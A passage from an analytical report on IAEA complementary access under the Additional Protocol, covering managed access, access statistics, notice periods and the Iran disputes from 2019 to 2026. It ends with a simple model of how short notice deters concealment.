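Sampling is much less useful in a building that has never held nuclear material. The unfinished Iraqi plants at Ash Sharqat and Al Furat would probably have produced clean samples if uranium had not yet arrived. But a clean sample does not show what a large hall full of unusual pipework is for, so the IAEA could say that its question was still open and ask to look around. Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that the Secretariat decides whether a question exists, and presumably it also decides whether one remains. However, inspectors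 would normally have to wait for the laboratory results before asking to look around.

A government can also treat access to such a place as negotiable. After "intensive bilateral consultations", Iran agreed to open two locations that the IAEA had specified, according to a joint statement described in World Nuclear News' *IAEA, Iran agree on access to nuclear sites*. The statement called Iran's cooperation voluntary.

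The protocol gives the IAEA somewhat stronger rights close to a site. Under Article 2.b, the agency can identify a place outside the site's boundary that it thinks may be connected with the work inside, and the state must make every reasonable effort to describe what happens there. The place then falls into the fourth class, where inspectors with an unresolved question may look around at once. This might have helped with the abandoned facility outside the fence at Pelindaba, if the IAEA had thought it was connected with the site.

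Article 9 also provides for sampling over a wide area, which could help find a plant whose location is unknown. The IAEA can't ask for this until the Board has approved the technique and the procedures for using it. Some European states doubted how useful it would be where borders are close and rivers run through several countries with nuclear industries.

### Managed access

Inspectors who have a right to enter a room do not necessarily have a right to see everything in it. Under Article 7, a state can ask for managed access, which means agreed limits on what they see. It can do so for three reasons:

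- to prevent the spread of information that could help someone build nuclear weapons;
- to meet safety or physical protection requirements, such as keeping the details of a guard system secret;
- to protect proprietary or commercially sensitive information.

Limits under managed access must not prevent the IAEA from doing what is necessary to give credible assurance that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities, or to resolve the question that led to the visit. The IAEA decides which activities are necessary, though the state decides which information is commercially sensitive. Greece wanted the article to state the IAEA's role explicitly, but the chairman thought that unnecessary because the committee already generally understood this. Managed access does not exempt a state from any of its duties to declare information about the place.

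Most delegations accepted the idea of managed access but disagreed about the reasons for it. Germany was especially worried about centrifuges. It argued that its late-1950s agreement with the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands to keep centrifuge technology classified had been one of the most effective non-proliferation measures ever. Germany wanted managed access to be compulsory because the protocol took safeguards into new territory. The Secretariat thought it inappropriate to force states to use managed access.

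Germany also proposed "classified" information as a ground. The Netherlands objected that a state could then label whatever it liked as classified. This was a strong objection, because a government could have kept inspectors out of a room simply by classifying the information in it. Germany offered to reconsider if the text covered security in some other way, and the chairman concluded that most delegations thought the word inadvisable.

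"National security" lasted longer as a proposed ground for managed access. The Secretariat had mentioned it in its first discussion paper, Australia supported it in 1996, and the chairman put it in brackets in his October draft. By January 1997 Australia had changed its mind because people could interpret the phrase in various ways. It suggested replacing the phrase with the actual concerns, physical protection and information useful for making weapons. Germany supported this, and the committee adopted it with small changes. The new wording still covers many real security secrets, but a government that says only that a building is important to national defence has not given a valid reason for managed access under the model text.

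The United States kept a national security exception, an option that states with comprehensive safeguards agreements did not have. In a 1997 letter to the Board, President Clinton promised to apply the whole protocol except where it involved information or locations "of direct national security significance to the United States".

### Covering the machines in a centrifuge workshop

Suppose the state has declared that the rotor-tube workshop from the earlier example makes 1,000 tubes a year, but another government's export figures suggest that the workshop bought enough special steel for 3,000. The inspectors want to look at the machines and the finished tubes, read the production and shipping records, and wipe some surfaces for traces of uranium. The owner wants to hide the tooling that shapes the tubes, the settings on the control screens and the drawings. These are commercial secrets, and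 they could also help another country build centrifuges, so the state has good grounds for managed access.

The owner hears of the visit at 11:00, and the inspectors can insist on entry at 10:00 the next day. The workshop is closed overnight, so the owner has eight working hours to prepare.

In the United States, the owner could spend half of that time deciding whether to let the inspectors in. Under the *Code of Federal Regulations*, the government seeks an administrative warrant if the owner does not consent within four hours of receiving the notice. An owner who waits until 15:00 has two working hours left that day and two the next morning. In that time, somebody has to walk through the workshop and list what is sensitive. BIS requires the owner to identify any national security information and any technology under military export controls. Staff then have to cover the tooling, switch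 off the screens, lock up the drawings and find the records the inspectors are entitled to see.

The state also has to agree the arrangements with the IAEA. If the owner covers an entire machine with a sheet, inspectors can't tell what it makes or whether there is a second machine behind it. Covering only the tooling might satisfy everyone, as long as the inspectors can see the rest of the machine and count the finished tubes. If the two sides discuss this only when the inspectors arrive, any disagreement will delay the visit. The American rules in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal code, also provide for a safety and security briefing of up to one hour after the inspectors arrive and before access begins. Inspectors who arrive at 10:00 may therefore not see the machines until 11:00, 25 hours after the notice.

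An owner could also use the same hours to remove evidence. Staff who carry drawings to a locked cabinet on Wednesday afternoon could also carry 2,000 undeclared tubes to a lorry, and a neighbour might take both for ordinary preparations for a visit. The records and steel purchases might still expose the owner, but the inspectors would no longer find the tubes.

If the same workshop stood on a nuclear site where inspectors were already working, the owner might get only two hours' notice. That is probably too little time to list the secrets, make the covers and agree everything with the IAEA from scratch. Rosenthal and colleagues found nothing in the negotiating record about how to fit managed access into such short notice. They suggest the IAEA and the state could address this in their subsidiary arrangements, the detailed agreements on how to carry out the protocol.

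Article 7.b partly solves this by letting a state tell the IAEA, when it submits its declarations, where it may want managed access. An early version would have required this information, which South Africa called impractical because a state could hardly keep it up to date for every building. The final text makes it optional. The Secretariat reported that states had used the procedure easily in the field trials and that it had helped to avoid unexpected situations. The owner of a workshop on a site could therefore have the covers ready and a plan agreed for using them, and might need only a few minutes when inspectors asked to come in.

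## How often the IAEA has used the right, and where

The IAEA carries out roughly 150 complementary accesses a year, so most site operators will rarely have to prepare for one. This is about one access for each state with an Additional Protocol, and about one in twenty of the agency's field activities. In 2019, nearly half were in Iran, Japan and Canada.

### The yearly count

The IAEA's field activities are inspections, design information verifications and complementary accesses. The agency counts each kind separately, so a single trip can add several activities to the total.

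| Period | Complementary accesses | All field activities | Share | Accesses per state with a protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 140 | 2,843 | 4.9% | 1.1 |
| 2018 | 183 | 3,011 | 6.1% | 1.4 |
| 2019 | 149 | 2,953 | 5.0% | 1.1 |
| July 2021 to June 2022 | 140 | 3,078 | 4.5% | 1.0 |

The figures for 2017 come from World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018* (2019). Those for 2018 and 2019 come from a much more detailed source, the IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020), which the agency marked for official use only but which is available online. World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on safeguards activities in 2019* (2020) gives the same number of accesses for 2019. The last row is from Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2023(2) IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2023), which cites a report by the IAEA's director general. The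 figure of 140 appears twice by coincidence.

The number of accesses rose by almost a third in 2018 and fell by almost a fifth in 2019. The IAEA says only that the number fluctuates with its verification needs. Inspectors carried out accesses in 51 states in 2018 and 35 in 2019, which suggests that the 2018 peak came at least partly from visiting more countries. Many of the extra countries were probably small. Among states with a protocol but no broader conclusion, the IAEA spent fewer days in the field in 2019, mainly because it did less in states with little or no nuclear material. So the 2018 peak doesn't look like a response to a crisis.

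The total in the last row is close to that of 2017, but it includes no accesses in Iran, which stopped applying the protocol in February 2021. In March 2024 the IAEA (2024) told its Board that it had been unable to carry out complementary access there for three years. In 2019 inspectors carried out 33 accesses in Iran and 116 in the rest of the world. By 2021–22 the number outside Iran had risen by about a fifth, to 140, though some of the increase may have been catching up after the pandemic.

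The pandemic had less effect on the IAEA's fieldwork than one might expect. *Nuclear Verification*, a chapter of the agency's annual report for 2020, records more than 2,850 field activities that year, even though staff spent about 2,400 days in quarantine. The total does not show whether complementary access held up as well as inspections did.

For more recent years, the number of complementary accesses can only be estimated roughly from total field activities. The IAEA carried out 3,136 field activities in 2023. If complementary access still made up 4.5% to 6% of them, there were about 140 to 190 accesses that year. The IAEA gave no count in its report for July 2024 to June 2025, but it reported that it had revised its safeguards plans for dozens of states, and that the expected number of field activities stayed the same or fell in almost all of them. A large increase in complementary access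 since 2022 therefore seems unlikely, though the IAEA could have shifted effort to it from other visits.

The detailed figures for 2019 are unusual because the Board normally releases only the opening parts of each implementation report. The restricted part includes the tables of how many accesses took place in each state.

### Where inspectors went in 2019

| Place | Complementary accesses | Inspections and design information verifications | Accesses as a share of all field activities |
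|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | 33 | 555 | 6% |
| Japan | 24 | 351 | 6% |
| Canada | 12 | 278 | 4% |
| South Korea | 7 | 77 | 8% |
| Ukraine | 7 | 63 | 10% |
| Kazakhstan | 6 | 21 | 22% |
| Taiwan | 6 | 20 | 23% |
| Germany | 5 | 211 | 2% |
| South Africa | 4 | 63 | 6% |

Another 27 states received one to three accesses each, and inspectors also visited one location belonging to the European Commission. Inspectors carried out no complementary access in 2019 in the other 96 of the 131 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and a protocol, or in the five recognised nuclear-weapon states.

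Iran's unusually high total of 33 accesses is weak evidence that the IAEA treated it with special suspicion, because inspectors were in Iran constantly that year for other reasons. Complementary access made up about the same share of their work there as in Japan, and only a slightly larger share than worldwide.

Iran's total was unusually high for its number of nuclear facilities, however, with 33 accesses for 21 facilities. The other states with both agreements, together with Taiwan, had 115 accesses for 582 facilities. Even if every access had gone to a different facility, each facility would have received one about every five years. The real average interval must be longer, because some accesses went to mines, workshops and other places outside nuclear sites.

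Inspectors carried out 103 of the 149 accesses, more than two thirds, in states or in Taiwan where the IAEA drew the broader conclusion that year, having found no sign of hidden nuclear work. The 61 states other than Iran that had a protocol but not the broader conclusion received only 12 accesses in total. This is a little surprising, since the IAEA is supposed to carry out complementary access "as necessary" before it draws the conclusion, but many of these states have hardly any nuclear activity, and the agency may have been waiting for their paperwork.

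All this fits a routine tool. The IAEA used it mostly in countries with large nuclear industries and good relations with the agency.

### How much notice, and what kind of place

The IAEA's tables do not divide the accesses by length of notice or by class of location, but they do allow some rough inferences.

In 2019 the IAEA carried out no inspections or design information verifications in Cuba, Kyrgyzstan or Namibia. The six complementary accesses in those countries therefore could not have been part of another visit and must have required 24 hours' notice. Kyrgyzstan and Namibia had an older arrangement for states with little nuclear material, which suspends most of the IAEA's ordinary inspection rights, so complementary access was practically the only way for inspectors to get in. Namibia mines uranium, and a mine is a likely destination for the two accesses there.

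These six accesses took 40 days in the field, including travel and rest, or almost seven days each. The other 143 took 242 days, or less than two days each, probably because inspectors fitted most of them into trips they were already making. The IAEA's regional offices in Japan and Canada may also explain part of the difference, since inspectors based there have less far to travel.

Inspectors on such a trip may still have to give 24 hours' notice, for example if they inspect a reactor on Tuesday and visit a mine on Thursday. But the Secretariat had planned to visit places on a site mainly during routine inspections, and the short field times are consistent with that. Most accesses in 2019 were probably on declared sites during other visits, so the IAEA could probably have given only two hours' notice for them. The tables do not show how often it did.

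The IAEA has used complementary access repeatedly at the damaged Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, where inspectors cannot reach the nuclear material in three of the reactors. To make sure that nobody removes material without its knowledge, the agency combines cameras and radiation detectors with frequent short-notice inspections and complementary access.

The IAEA must also inform a state of the results when it has raised a question or an inconsistency with that state. It sent 24 such statements in 2018 and 18 in 2019, about one for every eight accesses in both years. Visits to workshops outside sites and to undeclared places depend on such a question, so they were probably a small minority of accesses. The ratio is only a rough guide, because one statement might cover several visits, a state may answer a question without a visit, and some statements sent in 2019 will have concerned work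 done in 2018.

The best-documented visits to undeclared places were in Iran. In a report to its Board, the IAEA (2024) names one undeclared location that inspectors visited in 2019, Turquzabad, and two that they visited in 2020. At least one of the 33 accesses in Iran in 2019 was therefore to an undeclared location. The table does not show where the others took place, and they may not all have been searches for hidden work.

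Inspectors used their visits to look for traces of such work. They took 175 swipe samples during complementary access in 2019 and another 230 in the rest of their fieldwork. Complementary access made up about 5% of field activities but produced more than 40% of the swipe samples. But inspectors also routinely take swipes when checking ordinary buildings on reactor sites, so we can't tell from the samples how many visits began with a suspicion.

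The totals also don't show what inspectors found. In 2019 the IAEA sent states 66 statements of its conclusions from activities under the protocol, up from 49 in 2018. The count would be the same whether all 66 were reassuring or several raised serious problems.

### When inspectors could not get in

In 2019 three states kept inspectors out of areas inside declared facilities that the IAEA considered relevant to safeguards. The national authorities had said that these areas held no nuclear material, but without access the IAEA could not confirm that the facilities were free of undeclared material. By the end of the year, the IAEA had resolved one of the cases and made significant progress on the other two.

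Five more states did not provide timely access, or the equipment and services inspectors needed for planned work. These figures cover every kind of field activity, so it is unclear how many cases involved complementary access.

Some of the obstacles arose before inspectors reached the country. About a tenth of states caused problems with visas. About a fifth restricted which inspectors they would accept or were slow to accept them, which sometimes limited how quickly the IAEA could respond to new needs. The agency had difficulty getting equipment through customs in 14% of its shipments to countries outside the European Union. Syria and Saudi Arabia therefore had some basis for the worry about entry procedures that they raised in the negotiations. But the difficulties were concentrated in five states, so they are a poor reason to give every state two or three days' notice.

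Missing declarations are another obstacle. In 2019, 23 states with a protocol submitted no declarations under it, and 16 of them had never submitted any. Nearly all of them had little or no nuclear material. But without declarations, the IAEA has no list of sites, mines and workshops to choose from, and even an ordinary mine falls under the stricter rules for undeclared places.

The IAEA's public statement for 2023 still lists access among the problems with some national authorities, but only in general terms. It also reports that Iran withdrew its acceptance of several experienced inspectors that year, which seriously affected the agency's work at the enrichment plants. The withdrawal could not reduce the number of complementary accesses in Iran, which was already zero.

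A low number of visits can mean that the IAEA had no questions, that it could not get access, or that a visit would no longer be useful. Hiroshima for Global Peace reports that the IAEA decided against visiting a fourth undeclared location in Iran, Lavisan-Shian, because extensive clearance had already removed the traces.

Libya is an example of the second possibility. In 2019 the IAEA still could not verify what had happened to nuclear material that Libya had earlier declared at one location under its protocol, so it could not draw the broader conclusion for Libya that year, although it had done so before. The table of complementary accesses lists zero for Libya, as it does for Andorra, which has no nuclear facilities.

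## How long it takes from suspicion to entry

A government with something to hide usually has more warning of a visit than the advance notice the Additional Protocol requires. Its warning time starts with the first sign that inspectors may visit a place, which could be a letter from the IAEA, a newspaper story or an inspector's visa application, and ends when they walk in.

For a side building at a reactor, the time from suspicion to entry can be almost as short as the notice period, because the IAEA doesn't need an open question to ask for access there and may give only two hours' notice. The gap is much larger for places the state never declared. In 2020, inspectors entered two such places in Iran seven and eight months after the IAEA gave notice, and more than a year after it first asked about them.

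### Asking the state to explain

When a visit depends on a question or an inconsistency, Article 4.d normally gives the state a chance to clear it up first. This is sensible in most cases because many questions have ordinary explanations, such as a typing error in a table of exports, and a letter costs much less than a visit.

Article 4.d sets no deadline for the state to answer the IAEA's questions. If the IAEA asks in March about a workshop, gets an incomplete answer in April and writes again, the 24-hour notice period might not start until May. The IAEA decides when it has waited long enough. In the meantime, the state knows which building the agency is interested in, because the question has to identify it.

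The IAEA can skip this stage if waiting would defeat the purpose of the visit, but it must still give 24 hours' notice. The shortest total warning it can count on at a place outside a site is therefore one day, and only if nothing else has alerted the state. Using the exception also implies that the government might destroy evidence, which is probably one reason to ask first.

### Passing the notice to the owner

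The IAEA sends its notice to the government, which then has to tell whoever runs the location. In the United States, for example, section 8122 of title 22 of the US Code (reproduced by Counsel Stack) allows complementary access only after the government has issued its own written notice to the owner, operator or occupant. The government must do this as soon as possible after it hears from the IAEA, and it can post the notice at the location if it can't reach anyone.

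The government's notice must state the purpose of the visit, why the IAEA chose the place, the planned activities, the date and time, and the inspectors' names and titles. An owner who is hiding something therefore learns roughly what the inspectors suspect. The law also puts pricing, personnel, patent and research data off limits unless the protocol requires access to them, which gives a reluctant owner something to dispute when the inspectors arrive.

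Section 8123 deals with owners who object. An owner can refuse consent for any reason or none, and the administrative warrant that the government then seeks does not require evidence of a crime. If the owner of the rotor-tube workshop hears of the visit at 11:00 and withholds consent for the four hours that federal regulations allow, the government has 19 hours to get a warrant before the inspectors are due at 10:00 the next day, and the courts are closed for most of that time. When the IAEA gives two hours' notice or less, the government can enter without consent or a warrant, as far as the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches permits.

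The American solution suggests that a government can usually deal with private owners' objections within a day if the necessary law is already in place. A government that wanted a delay could choose not to pass such a law. The IAEA's notice period would still end on time, but the state might then say it was "unable" to provide access.

### Varamin and "Marivan"

Inspectors can't force their way in. If a state refuses access, the director general can write letters, negotiate and report to the IAEA's Board of Governors, which has 35 member countries. The Board can call on the state to cooperate, find it in breach of its safeguards agreement and refer the case to the Security Council. It holds regular meetings only every few months, so a state that refuses access can easily delay inspectors for months.

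In 2020, Iran delayed the IAEA's entry to two sites by about six months. At Varamin, the IAEA suspected that Iran had processed uranium ore until 2003. At the other site, which the agency calls "Marivan", it suspected outdoor explosive tests in the same year. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2020), a report that the director general sent to the Board that March, gives the dates of the agency's questions, its notices and Iran's refusal. The IAEA's 2021 report under the same title covers the rest of the dispute but doesn't give the exact days of entry.

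| Step | Varamin | "Marivan" |
|---|---|---|
| The IAEA asks Iran about the place | 9 August 2019 | 21 August 2019 |
| The IAEA gives notice of access | 26 January 2020 | 27 January 2020 |
| Day on which inspectors want to enter | 28 January | 30 January |
| Iran refuses | 27 January | 27 January |
| The Board calls for prompt access | 19 June | 19 June |
| Iran and the IAEA reach an agreement | 26 August | 26 August |
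| Inspectors enter | Between 26 and 31 August | About 28 to 30 September |
| Days from question to notice | 170 | 159 |
| Days from notice to entry | 213 to 218 | 245 to 247 |
| Days from question to entry | 383 to 388 | 404 to 406 |

The Associated Press' *UN atomic watchdog inspects disputed Iranian nuclear site*, published on 30 September 2020, puts the visit to "Marivan" in that week.

Iran was entitled to 24 hours' notice. The IAEA offered about two days for Varamin and three for "Marivan", and it ended up waiting more than 200 times the minimum period for each. A longer or shorter notice period in the protocol would have made almost no difference to these totals.

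The IAEA also spent more than five months seeking answers from Iran before it gave notice. It sent Iran the coordinates of both places and detailed information behind its questions, and sent reminders when Iran didn't reply. At "Marivan" it had seen activity since early July 2019 that was consistent with an effort to clean up part of the location. That looks like a good case for the exception in Article 4.d, and the IAEA could have requested access that summer.

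The clean-up also makes it hard to say when Iran's total warning time began. It started around the time of the IAEA's first question to Iran about a different undeclared location, sent on 5 July, and some six weeks before the IAEA asked about "Marivan". If Iran took the 5 July question as a sign that "Marivan" might be next, it had nearly 15 months to prepare for the visit.

#### What Iran argued

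On 27 January Iran told the IAEA verbally that it was "unable" to provide access to either place. A state that cannot provide access to an undeclared location must try to satisfy the IAEA by other means, but Iran offered none. In a letter the next day it wrote that it did not consider itself obliged to respond to allegations about past activities, which suggests it was unwilling to provide access.

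Iran set out its legal case in two notes to the IAEA's members. In the longer one, Iran's Permanent Mission to the IAEA's *Communication dated 8 June 2020*, it made three main complaints:

- The Board had closed the file on Iran's past nuclear work in December 2015, and the IAEA was trying to reopen it.
- The IAEA's questions rested on papers that Israel, which has not joined the NPT, said it had obtained in a secret operation. Iran considered them fabricated, and in any case did not accept intelligence material as a valid basis for a request.
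- If Iran answered these questions, it would face an endless series of new ones from the same papers.

The first complaint is weak because the Board had only ended its consideration of a particular list of issues, which does not stop the IAEA from asking about undeclared uranium later. The second is more serious, since a hostile government could use forged documents to send inspectors wherever it liked. But the protocol does not limit the sources the IAEA can base a question on, and a visit is a fairly good way to find out whether a document is false. The third worry is understandable, although a state can also shorten such a series by giving convincing answers. After inspectors had been waiting for more than four months, Iran added that its position on such a "non-urgent" matter should not count as a denial of access.

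Iran's Permanent Mission to the IAEA pointed out in its earlier note, *Communication dated 4 March 2020*, that inspectors had carried out 44 complementary accesses in the country in 2018, often at short notice. Iran could evidently grant access quickly. Averages can mislead here, because access worked dozens of times a year and then failed at two of the places that the IAEA was most suspicious about.

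#### The agreement and the samples

Iran agreed to the visits when Rafael Grossi, the director general, travelled to Tehran and met the president, 68 days after the Board's resolution of 19 June. According to Egypt Independent, the deal gave inspectors access on specific dates. Iran therefore had about another month between the agreement and the visit to "Marivan".

Inspectors took environmental samples at both places, and laboratories found man-made uranium particles in both sets. The IAEA sent Iran the results on 14 January 2021, more than three months after the second visit.

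In its February 2025 report on the same agreement, the IAEA considers Varamin to have been an undeclared pilot plant that milled uranium ore and converted it into other chemical forms between 1999 and 2003. Iran demolished most of the buildings in 2004, but the particles were still consistent with that work 16 years later. Iran denies that any nuclear activity took place there. The IAEA also believes that Iran carried out explosive experiments at "Marivan" in preparation for using neutron detectors. Iran offered a possible explanation in 2023 for the depleted uranium particles there, and the IAEA stopped treating the matter as outstanding but did not change its view of the experiments.

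The particles make it hard to believe that the papers behind the IAEA's questions were invented. The long delay did not remove the traces, though no one can know what else was at the two locations in the summer of 2019. In 2025 the IAEA still did not know where the uranium had gone.

### The 24-day procedure in the 2015 nuclear deal

The nuclear deal that Iran concluded with six major powers in 2015 contained a timetable for disputes of this kind. Like the protocol, it began with a request for clarification that had no deadline. If Iran's answer did not resolve the concern, the IAEA could request access to the undeclared place in writing, and a clock started:

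1. Iran and the IAEA had 14 days to agree on access or on another way to resolve the concern.
2. If they failed, the deal's Joint Commission had 7 days to consult and to advise on what Iran should do. Its eight members were Iran, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union, and five votes were enough.
3. Iran then had 3 days to carry out the measures.

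The procedure added a time limit on disputes, which Article 4 lacks, and a decision that Iran could not block even with the support of Russia and China. It also covered activities that broke the deal without involving undeclared nuclear material. The protocol's 24-hour notice period still applied to any request that Iran did not contest.

Critics of the deal treated the 24 days as a notice period. Benjamin Netanyahu, then Israel's prime minister, compared them to warning a drug dealer more than three weeks before a search. Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, objected that Iran could clear the equipment out of a small workshop and renovate the rooms in that time. Ernest Moniz, a nuclear physicist and then the US energy secretary, replied that work with uranium leaves traces that a few weeks of cleaning would be very unlikely to remove.

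The two sides partly had different kinds of work in mind. Moniz's answer is convincing for a room where people handled uranium, as the samples from Varamin later confirmed. It is much less convincing for assembling centrifuges that have never held uranium, or for testing a bomb's conventional explosives, where somebody could take the important evidence away by lorry.

Critics and defenders of the 24-day limit also compared it with different baselines, and the defenders had the better argument on this point. The limit looks like a large concession to Iran beside the protocol's nominal 24 hours, but a state that obeys the protocol grants access after a day in either case. If a state resists, the protocol alone sets no limit on the delay.

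Still, the process could have taken longer than 24 days. The clarification stage came before that period, and Iran could have ignored the Joint Commission. The other members would then have had to use the deal's general dispute procedure, which could take 35 days, followed by 30 days at the Security Council before UN sanctions returned. That makes 89 days from the request for access to any automatic penalty, not counting the clarification stage.

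The 2020 dispute didn't test the deal's timetable, because the IAEA based its requests on Iran's safeguards agreement and the protocol, and stated explicitly that they were unrelated to its work under the deal. If the timetable had started with the notice for Varamin on 26 January, it would have ended on 19 February, more than six months before inspectors got in. It is doubtful that Iran would have complied. The United States had left the deal in 2018, so the remaining Western members no longer had five votes, and Iran had much less to lose from the deal's collapse than in 2015.

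### Iran ends the arrangement

Iran signed an Additional Protocol in December 2003 but never brought it into force. It applied the protocol voluntarily until February 2006 and again, provisionally, from 16 January 2016. In a letter dated 15 February 2021, Iran told the IAEA that it would stop applying the protocol eight days later, on 23 February. This ended the agency's right to complementary access on one day's notice.

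Iran stopped applying the protocol less than six weeks after the IAEA had sent it the results from Varamin and "Marivan". A law that Iran's parliament passed in December 2020 already required this unless other countries lifted their sanctions, so the results probably did not cause the decision. But the IAEA could no longer return to either place under the protocol to follow up on its findings.

A state whose protocol is in force cannot lawfully do the same. The model text has no withdrawal clause, and the clearest lawful way to end the obligation is to withdraw from the NPT, which requires three months' notice. In practice, though, inspectors can get in only as long as the government cooperates.

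The loss extended beyond suspected secret locations. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (June 2026), inspectors have had no access since February 2021 to the workshops where Iran makes centrifuge parts and assembles and tests the machines. The agency therefore cannot estimate how many centrifuges Iran has.

### Access since the attacks of June 2025

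Iran's comprehensive safeguards agreement remained in force after 2021, and inspectors kept visiting its declared facilities under the rules for inspections and design information verification. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The IAEA asked for immediate access and Iran agreed. The visit was planned for 13 June, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The IAEA normally has to give a week's notice for design information verification, so Iran had accepted much shorter notice than it had to.

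Israel began bombing Iran that morning, and the IAEA cancelled the visit. The United States attacked three nuclear facilities on 22 June, and the agency had withdrawn its inspectors by the end of the month. In November 2026 the agency still had not seen the Isfahan plant and did not know its exact location.

#### The Cairo agreement

On 2 July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Inspectors nevertheless returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant on 27 August, eight days after the agency had given notice. On 9 September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would resume. The IAEA's November 2025 report to its Board describes two tracks:

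- For facilities that the attacks had not damaged, the IAEA would go on giving advance notice of inspections and design checks, as before.
- For damaged facilities, Iran would first send a report on their condition and on the nuclear material there, "at the earliest possible time". The two sides would then discuss how inspectors could verify it.

The second track set no date, and Iran did not send the report. The first track did not work well either. On 10 and 11 September the IAEA announced inspections at undamaged facilities in Tehran and Isfahan. It gave 14 days' notice instead of the usual seven, and Iran initially let inspectors into only one of the facilities, a research reactor in Tehran. More visits followed in October and November. Iran then told the IAEA that all cooperation depended on decisions by its Supreme National Security Council, so the IAEA was in effect requesting access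 whenever it gave notice.

The agreement lasted 72 days. On 20 November 2025 the Board adopted a resolution asking for regular reports on Iran's uranium stockpile, and Iran declared the agreement terminated the same day, but it did not end all access. According to the IAEA's February 2026 report, inspectors had visited 12 of the 13 undamaged facilities at least once since the attacks, all except a power plant in the early stages of construction. They had not entered any of the damaged facilities.

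#### Security against safeguards

Iran argues that nobody can expect a country under attack to allow normal inspections. In February 2026 it told the IAEA that the attacks and continuing threats had made such inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable" and inconsistent with its essential security. It added that removing the threats would create the conditions for further cooperation.

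Grossi replied the next day that Iran could not make its cooperation conditional on eliminating the threats it perceived. The IAEA holds that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. But the agency accepts that the attacks created an unprecedented situation, and it has offered to take Iran's security concerns into account when the two sides work out how inspectors would visit the damaged facilities.

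Iran's concern is reasonable, because an inspector's account of which tunnels and machines survived would help anyone planning another strike. Iran has also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. But this is mainly a reason to protect what inspectors learn. If a threat of attack justified suspending inspections, a state could shut inspectors out just when other governments were most worried about its intentions, and those governments would then be more likely to assume the worst.

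Meanwhile, the IAEA could only watch by satellite. On 6 February 2026 it told Iran that it had noticed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The agency asked to check the complex's contents as soon as possible. Iran replied the same day, repeating that normal inspections were untenable.

#### The war of 2026 and the position in November

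On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the IAEA stopped its inspections for a second time. It returned to Bushehr from 1 to 3 June. In mid-June, Iran and the United States signed a 14-point memorandum to end the war, and Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that Grossi expected inspections to go ahead. He took the memorandum to require access. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran* reported that Iran insisted key sites would stay closed until a final deal.

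Inspectors visited Bushehr once more in September, but the wider return did not happen. In November Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not continue while the American president was threatening Iran's nuclear facilities, as the Associated Press reported in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). The IAEA proposed "technical and gradual measures" and said it was ready to resume work at short notice.

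At the Board meeting of 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). According to the state broadcaster Press TV, Iran's ambassador replied that blaming his country confused the victim with the aggressor (*Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). Grossi told the Board that the only inspections in Iran during the previous quarter had been at Bushehr, a plant that runs on low-enriched Russian fuel.

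The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade, when the bombing began in June 2025. The agency aims to verify such material every month. By the day of the Board meeting, it had been unable to do so for more than 17 months.

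## Whether short notice deters concealment

Iran could keep inspectors waiting for months because it was willing to refuse them openly. Most governments would rather avoid such a dispute, so the prospect of a visit on a day's notice might deter one of them from starting secret nuclear work. Deterrence has been an official aim of safeguards since the 1970s, when INFCIRC/153 set the objective of detecting diversion in good time and deterring it "by the risk of early detection". Hirsch (2004) argues in *The IAEA Additional Protocol* that the protocol can't rule out a hidden weapons programme but makes one more expensive and much more likely to be detected.

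For short notice to deter a government, four things have to be true:

1. The government thinks that inspectors might come to the place.
2. It could not remove the evidence within the warning it would get.
3. Inspectors would recognise what was left.
4. Discovery would cost the government more than the violation would gain it.

The length of the notice mainly affects whether a government has time to remove the evidence. A government that expects no visit, or expects no punishment, has no reason to care how much warning it would get.

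### A simple model of detection

Leaving aside the cost of discovery, the argument fits into a rough formula:

chance of detection = chance of a visit × chance that the evidence survives the warning × chance that inspectors recognise it

Suppose the IAEA made 150 complementary accesses a year and picked each place at random from 1,300, about the number of facilities and other locations where it worked in 2024. The chance that a given place is not picked all year would be (1,299/1,300)¹⁵⁰, or 89%, so its chance of at least one visit would be 11%. Over five years, with 750 picks, that chance would rise to 44%.

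Nobody has measured the other two factors, so this table uses invented percentages for them, only to show when the length of the notice matters. The last column multiplies these percentages by the 44% chance of a visit.

| Secret work | Notice | Evidence survives | Inspectors recognise it | Detection within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processing uranium | 24 hours | 90% | 90% | 36% |
| Processing uranium | 2 hours | 95% | 90% | 38% |
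| Making centrifuge parts, without uranium | 24 hours | 20% | 60% | 5% |
| Making centrifuge parts, without uranium | 2 hours | 70% | 60% | 18% |
| Modelling a weapon on computers | 24 hours | 5% | 20% | 0.4% |
| Modelling a weapon on computers | 2 hours | 10% | 20% | 0.9% |

Shortening the notice from a day to two hours hardly matters for uranium, because traces stay behind anyway. It also does little about computer files, which somebody can delete or carry away in minutes. It makes a large difference for objects that a crew could load onto a lorry in a day but not in two hours.

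The 44% overstates the chance that inspectors would see a particular part of a place, because one visit doesn't cover all of it. If each place had 20 buildings and inspectors entered one per visit, a given building would have only a 3% chance of a visit in five years.

### Why real visits are not random

The IAEA does not choose locations for complementary access at random, and the negotiators of the Additional Protocol dropped a proposal to let it do so. In 2019 most states with a protocol had no complementary access. A government that has not had a visit for years may reasonably conclude that its own chance of one is well below 11%.

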